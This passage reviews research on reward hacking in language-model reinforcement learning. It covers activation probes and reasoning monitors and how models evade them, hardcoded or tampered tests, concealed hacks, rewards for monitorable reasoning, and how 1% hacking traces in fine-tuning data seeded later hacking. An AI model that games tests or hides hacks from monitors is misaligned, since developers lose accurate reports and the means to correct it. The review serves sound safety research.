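Zhou and Tao adapted these monitors from a method for auditing finished models, described in *Self-Commitment Latency* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). That paper tested a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics problems with and without a hint that contained the answer, and found that the model committed to its answer earlier when it had the hint. The method needs no reward model or judge, but it detects early commitment, not cheating itself. A model may also commit early to an honest answer when a problem is easy.

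Two programs count as a match only if their text is identical apart from spacing. A model can easily reproduce a short hardcoded program exactly, but it can write a general solution in many equivalent ways, so a general solution may get a low score even if the model chose its method immediately.

### How well the monitors separated hacks before training

Zhou and Tao first tested the monitors on 128 hacks and 128 answers that passed the hidden tests, all saved from the later part of the unmonitored run. They also tested a text judge, a language model given the problem, the visible test, the reasoning and the final code.

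Each monitor's performance was measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen hack a higher score than a randomly chosen answer that is not a hack, with ties counting as half. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses at random has 0.5. A monitor could be used in training only if its AUROC was at least 0.65 and the 95% confidence interval was entirely above 0.5.

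| Monitor | AUROC | 95% interval | Average score for hacks | Average score for answers passing the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.775 | 0.658–0.893 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Five-cut | 0.751 | 0.645–0.868 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| One-cut | 0.732 | 0.628–0.850 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Text judge | 0.505 | 0.415–0.589 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The three monitors that passed were only moderately good. An AUROC of 0.75 means that a monitor rates the honest answer as more suspicious than the hack in one comparison out of four. The monitors' intervals overlap so much that the small differences between their AUROCs mean little.

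The judge rated nearly everything as highly suspicious, even though it could see the code. This failure involved only one judge with one prompt, and other judges have done much better on similar tasks. Zhou and Tao left this judge out of training because of its low AUROC, so they did not test whether a weak judge would still have changed what the model learned.

### The same score with very different amounts of hacking

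The table gives the results for every run. The hacking rate and the two columns after it cover all 128 answers, and the last column gives the median score that each monitor contributed to training.

| Monitor used in training | Seed | Hacking rate | Passed all tests | Failed the visible test | Median trained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.4% | 0.0% | 1.6% | – |
| Probe | 0 | 95.3% | 0.8% | 3.9% | About 0 |
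| Probe | 1 | 96.9% | 0.8% | 2.3% | About 0 |
| Probe | 2 | 96.1% | 0.8% | 3.1% | About 0 |
| Five-cut | 0 | 15.6% | 42.2% | 42.2% | 0 |
| Five-cut | 1 | 93.8% | 0.8% | 5.5% | 0 |
| Five-cut | 2 | 88.3% | 3.1% | 8.6% | 0 |
| One-cut | 0 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 0 |
| One-cut | 1 | 13.3% | 30.5% | 56.2% | 0 |
| One-cut | 2 | 9.4% | 34.4% | 56.2% | 0 |

Three of the six models trained with the prefix monitors ended up hacking in most of their answers. These three got low monitor scores while still using the exploit. In the five-cut run with seed 1, 119 of the 120 hacks were still hardcoded answers to the visible test.

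Average monitor scores are no more informative than medians here. In the five-cut runs, the average was between 0.014 and 0.019 whether the model hacked rarely or nearly always. In the one-cut runs, a developer who chose the model with the lowest average score would have picked the one that hacked most. Its average was 0.020, compared with 0.127 and 0.154 for the other two.

The penalties recorded during training also don't show whether cheating has stopped. Each penalty depends on how an answer's score compares with the rest of its group, so the overall level of suspicion cancels out. If all eight answers in a group score 1, none receives a penalty, and the same is true if they all score 0. The average penalty was between 0.17 and 0.26 in all six prefix runs.

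Zhou and Tao call the three better runs "mixed" and do not claim that the monitor had brought hacking under control. In these runs, between 21% and 30% of the answers that passed the visible test failed a hidden one, though some of those failures may be ordinary bugs. The same uncertainty affects one of the worse runs, the five-cut run with seed 2. Of the 113 answers counted as hacks in that run, 86 did not hardcode the visible test, and Zhou and Tao did not establish what those answers did instead. The run's 88% hacking rate is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than the 94% for seed 1.

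The mixed runs also failed the visible test much more often. To find out why, Zhou and Tao read 30 failed answers from each of the three mixed runs and judged 88 of the 90 to be genuine attempts at a general solution. The models from these runs appear to have continued attempting to solve the problems, often unsuccessfully, whereas the other models stopped doing so and passed the visible test nearly every time.

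### A probe read in the wrong place

The probe had the highest AUROC before training, yet all three models trained against it hacked in more than 95% of their answers. The probe's score was about 0.000000001 from the first recorded training step to the last. Because the score was already near zero when training began, the models cannot have learned to lower it.

Zhou and Tao traced this to where the probe read the activations. In the test before training, it read them at the end of the model's code. During training, the software added a fixed question about whether the model had responded truthfully, along with the answer "Yes", and the probe read the activations at the end of this added text. A probe fitted to the patterns at one position may give meaningless results at another.

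A score this low also leaves training with almost nothing to act on. The probe turns a weighted sum of activations, s, into a score q = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), whose slope is

dq/ds = q(1 − q)

When q is close to zero, the slope is too. The probe therefore subtracted almost nothing from the reward and put almost no pressure on the activations. Zhou and Tao describe these runs as close to training without a monitor, so they don't show how a working probe would have performed. Running the probe on a few known hacks at the position used in training would have exposed the problem beforehand.

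When later applied to the final models' answers at the position where it had originally worked, the probe gave average scores of 0.58 to 0.68 for the models trained against it, so it did score their answers as suspicious. But even there, its scores did not match how often the models hacked in the other runs. The five-cut model that hacked in 88% of its answers averaged 0.25, while the one that hacked in 16% averaged 0.54.

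### Why one seed misleads and three cannot rank the monitors

If Zhou and Tao had used only seed 0, the five-cut monitor would have looked fairly successful, with 16% hacking, and the one-cut monitor would have looked useless, with 93%. With only seed 1, they would have reached the opposite conclusion, because the figures were 94% and 13% respectively.

Such large differences are possible because the change to hacking was fairly sudden. Every monitored run began with a mixture of honest answers and hacks. In six of the nine, the share of answers passing the hidden tests then dropped below 10% and stayed there for at least five steps. The drop came as early as step 28 and as late as step 96. GRPO reinforces whatever the model happens to sample, so a few lucky early hacks probably make more hacks likely, and small random differences can grow.

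The step at which training stops matters for the same reason. If Zhou and Tao had stopped at step 90, the five-cut run with seed 2 would have counted as mixed. The three runs that were still mixed at step 120 might also have changed later. Running the same seed again may also give a different result. The first attempt at the one-cut run with seed 0 collapsed into answers that never passed the visible test, and Zhou and Tao discarded it and ran it again.

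Two one-cut runs and one five-cut run stayed mixed, which is as even as a split of three runs can be, so it isn't evidence that the one-cut monitor is better. Even a split of three to none wouldn't be convincing. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs stay mixed, and two of them put all three under the same monitor, so that split would have a probability of 2/20, or 0.1, if the monitors were equally good. With four seeds for each monitor, the probability that all four runs under one monitor stay mixed and none under the other do would be 2/70, or about 0.03. Four seeds per monitor is therefore the minimum for a convincing difference, and it is enough only if the split is that complete.

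It is also unclear whether the prefix monitors helped, because there was only one run without a monitor. The probe did almost nothing, so its three runs can roughly be counted as runs without a monitor too. All four of these runs ended in heavy hacking, and all three mixed runs were among the six with prefix monitors. If the prefix monitors had no effect, all three mixed runs would fall among those six by chance one time in six.

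These limits do not weaken the main finding that a zero score can occur with either light or heavy hacking, because one example of each is enough to show this. Estimating how often each outcome occurs would take many more runs.

### Accuracy before training and accuracy during it

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* gives stronger evidence that a monitor's offline accuracy is a poor guide to how well it performs during training. The evidence comes from ten seeds per setting, but the models wrote no chain of thought.

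The researchers compared real monitors with artificial ones that made random errors, as in the first LeetCode study. The artificial monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as probes and judges that were equally or more accurate before training. A real monitor tends to miss the same kinds of hack each time, which gives the model a pattern to exploit that random errors don't.

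Four language models used as judges were about equally accurate on saved answers, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy once a model was training against them. Models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for models trained against Qwen3 235B. The researchers say these results need testing with more judges. Letting the judge reason before its verdict made Qwen3 235B more accurate at the end of training but GLM 5.1 less accurate, so extra reasoning does not reliably help.

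Together with Zhou and Tao's results, this suggests that developers should choose a monitor by how it performs during trial training runs. Offline AUROC is useful for ruling out monitors that don't work at all, provided that the monitor gets its input from the model in the same way during the test as it will during training.

### Whether activations still reveal the hack

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a workshop paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, reports that a model's activations can reveal reward hacking even when its reasoning no longer does. In its experiments, open models were trained on a joint reward from the task and a monitor that read their reasoning, until they misbehaved while writing harmless-looking text.

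The paper used two environments. MBPP exercises have an honest solution, so a model could in principle earn both parts of the reward without cheating. In Largest Island, a model can earn the task reward only by hacking, so it can only hack openly, hide the hack or fail. The MBPP result is therefore better evidence that a model will hide its cheating when an honest solution is available.

In these experiments, linear probes on activations during reasoning kept a high recall after the models had learned to evade the text monitor. Activations during reasoning and answering also became less similar as the models learned to hack. This may mean that the model's processing while it reasons becomes less closely tied to what it does when it answers. However, a difference in activations cannot establish this without an experiment that alters the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes.

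The published abstract gives no figures for these findings, and without the probes' false positive rate, the high recall is hard to interpret. The interpretation also depends on what the probes were fitted to distinguish. If a trained model hacks in nearly every answer, a probe could score well by recognising that model's text rather than the hacks themselves. To rule this out, researchers would have to test the probes on honest answers and hacks from the same trained model.

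*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) also used probes on activations to detect three signals linked to reward hacking before the model wrote its answer. The AUROCs were between 0.85 and 0.90, and between 0.81 and 0.86 on kinds of exploit that the probes had not been fitted on. The signals appeared before open hacking did. Removing the corresponding directions from the activations reduced hacking, which suggests that the signals help cause it. A high AUROC alone cannot show this.

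*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias, and found that removing the text that gave the behaviour away lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points. On models the researchers trained to sandbag without ever mentioning it, the AUROC was 0.51, compared with 0.89 when such text was present. Obfuscated hacking also removes this kind of text, so a probe that mainly responds to what the model has written could fail along with the text monitor. The results may conflict because the behaviours differ. A model about to hardcode a test has to produce a specific program, and its activations may carry information about that program even when the text doesn't.

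### Probes inside and outside the reward

The workshop paper and Zhou and Tao's study used probes differently, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. Zhou and Tao made the probe part of the training reward, though at a position where it had no effect. The workshop paper's reward used a text monitor, which suggests that its probes only measured the result, though the abstract does not confirm that they were kept out of training. If they were kept out, the models had no direct incentive to change what the probes read, and the high recall shows only that training against a text monitor did not happen to stop the probes from working.

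*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* examines training with a working probe in the reward. The researchers gave the same text to the original model and the trained model and compared the probe's scores, so any difference must come from changes in the activations. With the standard probe, the trained models' scores were lower by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. At first the models produced hacks that the probe would have missed anyway, and their activations shifted only after hacking had become common.

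The activations can also shift when the model behaves well. The researchers fitted another probe to hacks from the first three unmonitored seeds and used it as a penalty. When they reran those seeds, the penalty prevented hacking and the probe's scores did not shift. On seven new seeds, it still suppressed hacking, but the probe's score for the same text fell by 0.32. The low scores in these runs came from both better behaviour and changed activations, and the two effects cannot be separated using the scores alone. When they used a probe only to screen out flagged answers, the activations did not shift, but some models still learned to hack in ways the probe missed.

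Refitting the probe as the model changes may help. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes to train models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to be less harmful or more honest. With a fixed probe, the activations soon moved to the side the probe classified as harmless, but the harmful behaviour remained. When the researchers refitted the probe after every update, the behaviour improved, and a new probe fitted after training still detected harmfulness or dishonesty about as well as before.

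The study did not cover reward hacking, where its method may be harder to use. Each refit relied on examples already labelled as harmful or harmless, or as honest or dishonest. A developer who does not know about a flaw in the tests has no labelled hacks for refitting a probe.

A developer who knows about the flaw can often check the answers directly. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a small experiment in which a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to exploit a planted bug in an arithmetic checker. Probes detected the hacks almost perfectly, but simple checks on the output did just as well, because the only hack the model learned was to copy a value from the prompt. In Zhou and Tao's experiment, too, the hidden tests distinguished light hacking from heavy hacking.

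## Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

Developers can also try to change the reasoning instead of the monitor. Anwar and colleagues added a reward that is higher when a model's reasoning makes its answer easier to predict. This reward reduced hacking on MBPP, BigMath and Lean, even though the monitor penalty still applied. It needs no labels showing which answers are hacks. It is based on an information-theoretic account of when reasoning can help a monitor.

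### How much a monitor can gain from reading the reasoning

Write X for the prompt, Z for the reasoning, O for the answer, and Y for the property the monitor looks for, here whether the answer is a hack. The conditional mutual information between reasoning and answer, given the prompt, is

I(O; Z | X) = E[ ln( π(O | X, Z) / π(O | X) ) ]

This measures how much information the reasoning provides about the answer, on average, beyond the prompt. Replacing O with Y gives I(Y; Z | X), the information that the reasoning provides about hacking.

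Now compare two ideal monitors that know exactly how the model behaves. One sees only the prompt, and the other also reads the reasoning. The second monitor's gain in accuracy, δ, satisfies

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

To prove the upper limit, Anwar and colleagues first show that the gain cannot exceed the average difference between the two monitors' probabilities for Y. They then use Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, to limit that difference in terms of the mutual information.

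If the reasoning carries 0.02 nats of information about hacking (nats are the unit for natural logarithms), reading it can improve accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. An ideal monitor can answer a yes-or-no question correctly at least half the time from the prompt alone, so the gain never exceeds 50 points. The bound reaches 50 points at 0.125 nats, so it is only useful below that amount.

A second result gives the minimum information needed for a given accuracy. If the prompt leaves hacking and honesty about equally likely, the reasoning must carry at least 0.119 bits for 70% accuracy, 0.531 bits for 90% and 0.919 bits for 99%. (One bit is about 0.69 nats.)

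Reasoning that predicts the answer is necessary for any gain, but it isn't sufficient. The information about the answer splits into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The second part covers details of the answer that have nothing to do with hacking. Suppose a model always mentions in its reasoning whether its program will use a loop or recursion, and hacks equally often with either. Its reasoning helps predict the program but does not help a monitor find hacks.

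A real monitor's accuracy falls short of an ideal monitor's by at most √(2ε). Here ε is no larger than the sum of two divergences between probability distributions. The first, the information gap, measures how badly the monitor misreads what the reasoning implies about the answer. The second, the elicitation error, measures how badly it misjudges the answer itself.

Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate in current models, but the hidden hacks in their own penalised MBPP runs seem to result more from an information gap. Even a monitor that could recognise every hardcoded program would miss a hack if it predicted an honest program from the reasoning. Their MBPP monitor was a copy of the model from before training, so its predictions probably became less accurate as training changed the model. Using the trained model itself to predict the answers would remove the information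 gap.

### Estimating the information from a group of attempts

Calculating π(O | X) exactly would mean averaging over all the reasoning a model could write. GRPO already samples several responses to each prompt, so Anwar and colleagues average over the K pieces of reasoning in the group instead:

Î = ln π(o | x, z) − ln[ (1/K) · Σ π(o | x, z_k) ]

Suppose there are four attempts. The first attempt's answer has a probability of 0.8 given its own reasoning, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 given the reasoning from the other three. The mean is 0.3, so the estimate is ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the answer has a probability of 0.8 given the reasoning from any of the four attempts, the estimate is ln(0.8/0.8) = 0. The estimate cannot exceed ln K, which is 1.39 for four attempts and 2.77 for the 16 used in training. On average, it understates the true mutual information.

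The second case shows that the estimate does not directly measure how easy a model is to monitor. If the reasoning in all four attempts openly described the same hack, the estimate would still be close to zero, because the reasoning would not help tell the attempts apart. This seems to have happened on MBPP. The monitor was far more accurate for the models trained on task reward alone than for the penalised models, yet their estimates averaged 0.002 and 0.004 nats per token respectively.

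To turn the estimate into a reward, Anwar and colleagues divide it by the answer's length in tokens, multiply it by a constant a, and cap it at b:

R_MI = min(a·Î, b)

On MBPP, a was 20 and b was 0.5. If the answer in the first example were a 40-token program, it would earn 20 × 0.98/40, or 0.49.

The new reward is small compared with the two points the model loses on MBPP when the monitor flags it. An honest solution and a concealed hack both earn 2 from the tests and the monitor. The new reward can raise the honest solution to 2.5, but it adds little to the hack if the reasoning before it contains little information about the code. An open hack earns at most 0.5 in total, so admitting to a hack still earns less than concealing it. The reward therefore probably works on MBPP mainly by breaking the tie in favour of honest solutions, which the model can often find.

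### Results on the three tasks

Anwar and colleagues added the new reward to the task reward and monitor penalty. For comparison, they trained other models with an "oracle" reward, which uses the true labels to add 1 when the monitor's verdict is correct and subtract 1 when it is wrong. The last column shows the accuracy of a monitor that never flags anything.

| Task | Added reward | Hacking rate | True pass rate | Monitor accuracy | Accuracy if never flagging |
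|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Mutual information | 11.9% | 71.2% | 88.9% | 88.1% |
| MBPP | Oracle | 5.5% | 79.3% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| BigMath | Mutual information | 1.3% | 19.0% | 94.3% | 98.7% |
| BigMath | Oracle | 0.7% | 25.6% | 94.4% | 99.3% |
| Lean 4 | Mutual information | 25.8% | 23.3% | 51.2% | 74.2% |
| Lean 4 | Oracle | 6.3% | 31.9% | 80.8% | 93.7% |

With the penalty alone, the models hacked in 72% of their answers on MBPP, 97% on BigMath and 98% on Lean. With the mutual-information reward, the MBPP models unlearned the hacking that their initial fine-tuning had taught them. Hacking never emerged on BigMath, and it became much less common on Lean but did not disappear. The result was similar for Gemma-4-12B-IT on Lean, where the hacking rate was 18%, compared with 98% under the penalty alone.

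The BigMath result is harder to explain than the MBPP one. Even models trained on the true reward solved only about 24% of the problems, and the new reward could add at most 0.1, so hacking should still have earned more on average. However, the new reward has no lower limit, and at −0.16, the average estimate the penalised BigMath models reached, it would have subtracted about 0.48. This reduces the advantage of hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

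These figures show that the models hacked less, but the monitor's high accuracy is little evidence that it caught the hacks that remained. Most of the answers were not hacks, so a monitor that never flagged anything would have been about as accurate or more accurate in every row. On Lean, the monitor also wrongly flagged at least 31% of the answers that were not hacks.

The oracle reward generally did better, but it uses the true reward in training. On MBPP, a hack earns a total of 1 whether or not the monitor flags it, because the oracle reward cancels the benefit of concealment. An honest solution that the monitor doesn't flag earns 3, and an honest failure earns 2. A developer with the labels this requires could train on the true reward directly, so the oracle reward is more useful as a reference point than as a remedy.

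### Whether the model can game the new reward

A model could also make its answer predictable by copying it into the reasoning. On Lean, 53% of responses from models trained with the new reward had the whole answer in the reasoning, compared with none from models trained on the true reward. When Anwar and colleagues deleted the copied text and reran the monitor, its accuracy changed by at most 1.5 percentage points on any of the three tasks, so the monitor was not relying on the copies. The models may still have learned to copy because copying earned reward.

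They interpret the Lean copies as drafts. The models did revise their drafts more often than others, but only in about 5% of responses.

To test for deliberate gaming, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B for 500 steps on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They used a standard prompt, one telling the model that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, and one describing the estimator and how to exploit it. A language model judge counted a response as explicit gaming if GPT-OSS-120B intentionally tried to exploit the grading.

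| Reward | Prompt | Accuracy | Information estimate | Reasoning with two or more copies of the answer | Explicit gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Standard | 81.6% | 0.051 | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Mutual information | Says what is rewarded | 91.3% | 0.064 | 55.1% | 0.9% |
| Mutual information | Explains the estimator | 90.0% | 0.058 | 26.0% | 1.1% |
| Task only | Standard | 91.4% | 0.039 | 0.6% | 0.0% |
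| Task only | Explains the estimator | 89.8% | 0.041 | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Anwar and colleagues conclude that gaming was rare and did not meaningfully affect the estimate. They point out that repeating an answer earns nothing if the other attempts' reasoning predicts the same answer. To gain from gaming, a model would have to produce varied answers across attempts and make each one predictable only from its own reasoning. They found no sign that the answers had become more varied.

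The table gives some reason for caution. When the prompt explained what was rewarded, repeated answers became about 14 times as common and the estimate rose by 26%. The judge also relied on signs of intent in the text, so it could have missed a model that learned to repeat answers without discussing why. Still, legibility and coverage both stayed above 3.5 out of 4, so explaining the reward to a capable model did not quickly ruin its reasoning in this test.

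### Runs in which the remedy failed

The clearest failures came from the equations experiment, in which a model had no honest way to satisfy both the task and the monitor reward. With the mutual-information reward added, five runs of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model ended in three different ways:

- In one run, the model gave up on misleading the monitor and solved nearly every equation with clear reasoning.
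- In three runs, it partly misled the monitor and solved somewhat more equations than without the new reward.
- In one run, the prompt told the monitor to accept reasoning even if it seemed incomplete. The model still misled the monitor almost completely, but lost much of its ability to solve the equations. This run had by far the highest information estimate.

The last run shows a weakness in the method. The estimate uses the model's own probabilities, so reasoning can earn the reward if it helps the model predict its answer, even when nobody else can follow it. Anwar and colleagues suggest using another model's probabilities, such as the monitor's, but did not test this.

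The 7-billion-parameter model still misled the monitor in 80% of cases under the original monitor prompt. When the prompt told the monitor to accept reasoning that seemed incomplete, the new reward almost completely restored its accuracy.

The constants a and b also need careful tuning. When the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on MBPP, a low cap left too much hacking, while with a high cap the model wrote very simple reasoning and often no working code. SmolLM3 hacked slightly more with a higher cap. The DeepSeek model's estimates were almost 100 times smaller, so a had to be much larger. On BigMath, with one choice of constants, the 7-billion-parameter model started hacking after about 750 steps in one run. Training with the new reward needs no labels, but the researchers could see which settings worked because they had the true reward. A developer without the true reward would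 find these failures much harder to notice.

Even with well-chosen constants, the models solved 71% of MBPP problems and 23% of Lean problems, compared with 78% and 34% for models trained on the true reward.

### Repairing a model that already conceals its hacks

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same idea could undo concealment that a model had learned. They further trained a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model that already hacked the reward on MBPP and evaded the monitor. The new training concentrated on the responses with the least informative reasoning and used no feedback from the monitor. The full version also penalised the model for changing which answers it gave after a given piece of reasoning, which discourages it from giving its reasoning a private meaning.

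The last column is the hacking rate multiplied by the share of hacks that the monitor missed.

| Model | Hacking rate | True pass rate | Monitor recall | False positive rate | Hidden hacks, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 85% |
| Mutual information only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 5% |
| Full version | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 17% |

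Unlike the earlier accuracy figures, these recall figures are direct evidence that some of the remaining hacks became visible, although the monitor still missed more than 60% of them after the full training. Most of the improvement came from the model hacking less. The version without the extra penalty had the fewest hidden hacks, but about 69% of its answers failed even the visible tests, so it mostly replaced hacks with code that didn't work.

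### Training for monitorability directly

An earlier attempt to reward monitorability directly, in *Reasoning Under Pressure* (MacDermott and colleagues, 2025), was less successful. Anwar and colleagues report in the follow-up paper that rewarding monitor accuracy produced only limited and inconsistent gains. That approach needs the correct label for every response and trains for one monitoring task, whereas the mutual-information reward uses no labels and isn't specific to any task. Anwar and colleagues suggest that a right-or-wrong signal gives a model little guidance on how to change its reasoning.

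This cannot be the whole explanation, because the oracle reward gives the same kind of signal and worked well. The oracle runs also rewarded the model for avoiding the monitor's flags. Together with the true labels, this gave honest work the highest reward. This incentive may matter more than how detailed the feedback is.

Other work suggests that direct training can succeed when the feedback is richer. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe how added evidence, hints or pressure in a prompt affected their answers. One of their three methods was reinforcement learning with a reward based on a judge's separate assessments of the reasoning and the answer. All three methods generally improved monitoring scores, though the gains varied with the model and monitor. Fu, Li and colleagues also object that mutual information can reward details unrelated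 to what the monitor is looking for. This fits the theory, in which mutual information is necessary but not sufficient for monitoring.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model for reasoning that helps a second model predict how the first would answer altered versions of a question. Reasoning in a private code would receive little reward, because the second model has to understand it. They found that having a language model rewrite unfaithful reasoning was five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone. The improvement applied to cues that push a model towards an answer, but not to cues that push it away from one.

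## Learning concealment from examples and learning it from reward

A model can learn concealment by being trained to copy disguised reasoning, although Hase and Potts found that training on rewritten reasoning can also correct the problem. Whether a model that learned concealment from examples is a fair stand-in for one that learned it from reward depends on how each kind of training changes the model.

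### Two training signals

Write y for a whole response, meaning the reasoning and answer together. Imitation raises the log-probability of the responses in a fixed dataset D. Its gradient is

E[ ∇log π(y | x) ], with y drawn from D

Reinforcement learning draws responses from the model itself and weights each by its advantage A:

E[ A(y) · ∇log π(y | x) ], with y drawn from π

In imitation learning, the model trains on whatever responses someone put in the dataset, whether or not they would fool a monitor or their answers pass the tests. In reinforcement learning, it trains only on responses it produces itself, and the monitor's verdict affects the update through the advantage, A.

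The difference is largest for rare behaviour. Suppose a model has only two possible responses to a prompt, a concealed hack with probability p and an honest failure. A single parameter θ sets the odds, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If the hack earns 1 and the failure earns 0, the gradients with respect to θ are

imitation: 1 − p

reward: p(1 − p)

When the model produces a concealed hack once in 1,000 samples, imitation pushes it towards that hack 1,000 times as hard as reward does. GRPO narrows this gap by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but it still cannot reinforce a concealed hack when no sample in the group contains one.

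The two routes differ in where the training text comes from, not in the loss function. The post *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* used expert iteration. In this method, researchers sample responses from a model, keep the high-reward ones and fine-tune the model on them. With rewards of 0 and 1, the first such update points in the same direction as the policy gradient. Expert iteration uses supervised fine-tuning, but all the text comes from the model and is selected by reward, so any concealment that resulted would count as discovered.

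| Method | Who writes the responses | What decides which responses training reinforces |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | A person or another model | The choice of dataset |
| Expert iteration | The model being trained | The reward, as a filter |
| Reinforcement learning | The model being trained | The reward, through the advantages |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Others first, then the model | The dataset, then the reward |

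### What each signal should leave behind

Concealment learned from reward should be adapted to the monitor used in training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* gives some evidence of this, although its models wrote no chain of thought. The researchers found text features that correlated with a judge's mistakes. Several were more common among hacks from runs with the judge than among hacks from unmonitored runs, with one rising from 5% of hacks to 29%. The examples in an imitation dataset are not adapted to a monitor in this way unless the dataset's makers kept only traces that got past one.

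The fit can be measured by comparing the training monitor with monitors that played no part in training:

fit = (recall of other monitors − recall of training monitor) after training − the same difference before training

Suppose all the monitors start with a recall of 90%. If the training monitor's recall falls to 10% and the others' falls to 30%, the fit is the difference between the two drops, or 20 percentage points. A model that learns by imitating traces written without any particular monitor in mind should have a fit close to zero.

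A small fit would not prove that a model had learned by imitation, however, because different monitors can share the same weaknesses.

Learning from examples and learning from reward should also differ in how much the reasoning affects the answer, at least on some tasks. The writer of a disguised trace usually starts with the hack and puts harmless reasoning in front of it. That reasoning does little to determine the answer, so a model trained on such traces can learn to predict the hack from the prompt alone. A model trained with reward can do the same when the hack is hardcoding, but when a hack depends on written reasoning, unhelpful reasoning makes it fail. Imitation has no such feedback, so a model could learn to write convincing reasoning and then hack badly.

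Transfer to new tasks is less useful for telling whether a model learned concealment from examples or from reward. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers fine-tuned models to hack on tasks where the harm was minor. Successful hacking on tasks with serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. When they fine-tuned only on tasks without oversight, successful hacks that required evading oversight still rose from 23% to 50%. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which probably helped the behaviour transfer. Even so, models can evidently learn more from examples than the specific text they imitate, so concealment that transfers to a new task could have come from either route.

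Whether concealment persists is harder to predict. When training continues without the monitor penalty, open and concealed hacks earn the same task reward, so training no longer favors concealment, whether the model learned it from examples or from reward. Its persistence then depends on how often the model still samples the alternatives and on what else the earlier training changed.

Some evidence suggests that tests run straight after fine-tuning are a poor guide to how a model will behave after later reinforcement learning. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an attempt to fine-tune models on synthetic documents so that learning to reward hack would not make them more widely misaligned. Behavioural tests suggested that the models had adopted the intended belief, but reinforcement learning still led to misalignment. The same technique did steer later reinforcement learning when the documents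 taught a new association instead of overriding an existing one. Researchers have also reported that training on documents about monitoring can change how a model reasons. Documents differ from examples of disguised reasoning, so these results are only a warning about what imitating such examples might do.

### How 1% of the data taught models to hack

Khalifa and colleagues found the opposite problem in Countdown-Code, where hacking seemed absent after models learned by imitation but returned when they learned from reward. The environment uses an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 3 + 5 + 8 to reach 16.

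The model receives two Python files. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and the other contains the test that checks the expression. The model returns both files, so it can solve the puzzle, change the puzzle or rewrite the test. The task reward depends on whether the returned test passes, with a small bonus for correct formatting. The true reward checks the expression against the original numbers and target. A wrong answer can pass only if the model tampered with a file, so ordinary bugs do not count as hacks.

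To prepare models for reinforcement learning, the researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, including summaries of its reasoning. They kept the 15,599 that passed the returned test, a common way to filter such data. But o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution, and some of those cheating solutions passed the test. About 190 traces, or 1.2% of the final dataset, contained hacks that nobody had asked for.

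Without this fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six and repeated the reinforcement learning. Hacking rates were close to zero at the start but rose within about 100 steps, except in Llama-3.1-8B, which stayed near zero throughout. Rates peaked at 80 to 90% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and remained below 20% in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B.

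A control run makes it very likely that the hacks, rather than fine-tuning in general, were responsible. When the researchers removed the hacking traces and gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero. The model also solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than under any other remedy they tried.

They next varied the proportion of hacks in datasets of exactly 2,000 traces, using three models with 3 billion parameters each. Models generally started hacking sooner when the proportion was higher. With 5% hacks, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at a hacking rate of about 19%, compared with 45 to 52% at the higher proportions. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% at every proportion, even with only 100 hacks in the dataset. It had stayed below 20% after training on the original dataset, which contained 190. For this model, the proportion of hacks seems to matter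 more than their number, perhaps because honest examples counteract them.

The imitated examples may also have determined which hack the model kept using. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test in practically all its hacks, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the two models that learned to hack from reward alone, instead changed the target to a number it could reach. The two models differ in size, which could also explain the difference. If the examples were the cause, reinforcement learning strengthened the tendency they had taught.

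Hacking also spread beyond the puzzles. On HumanEval, the hacking rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the other model that could learn to hack without examples, rose from 4% before any training to 41% after both stages. On harder LeetCode problems, the three models tested reached 10 to 14%. These rates are shares of the answers that passed the visible tests. The models had apparently learned something broader than one trick, since they hardcoded visible test results on HumanEval, while their training had involved tampering with files.

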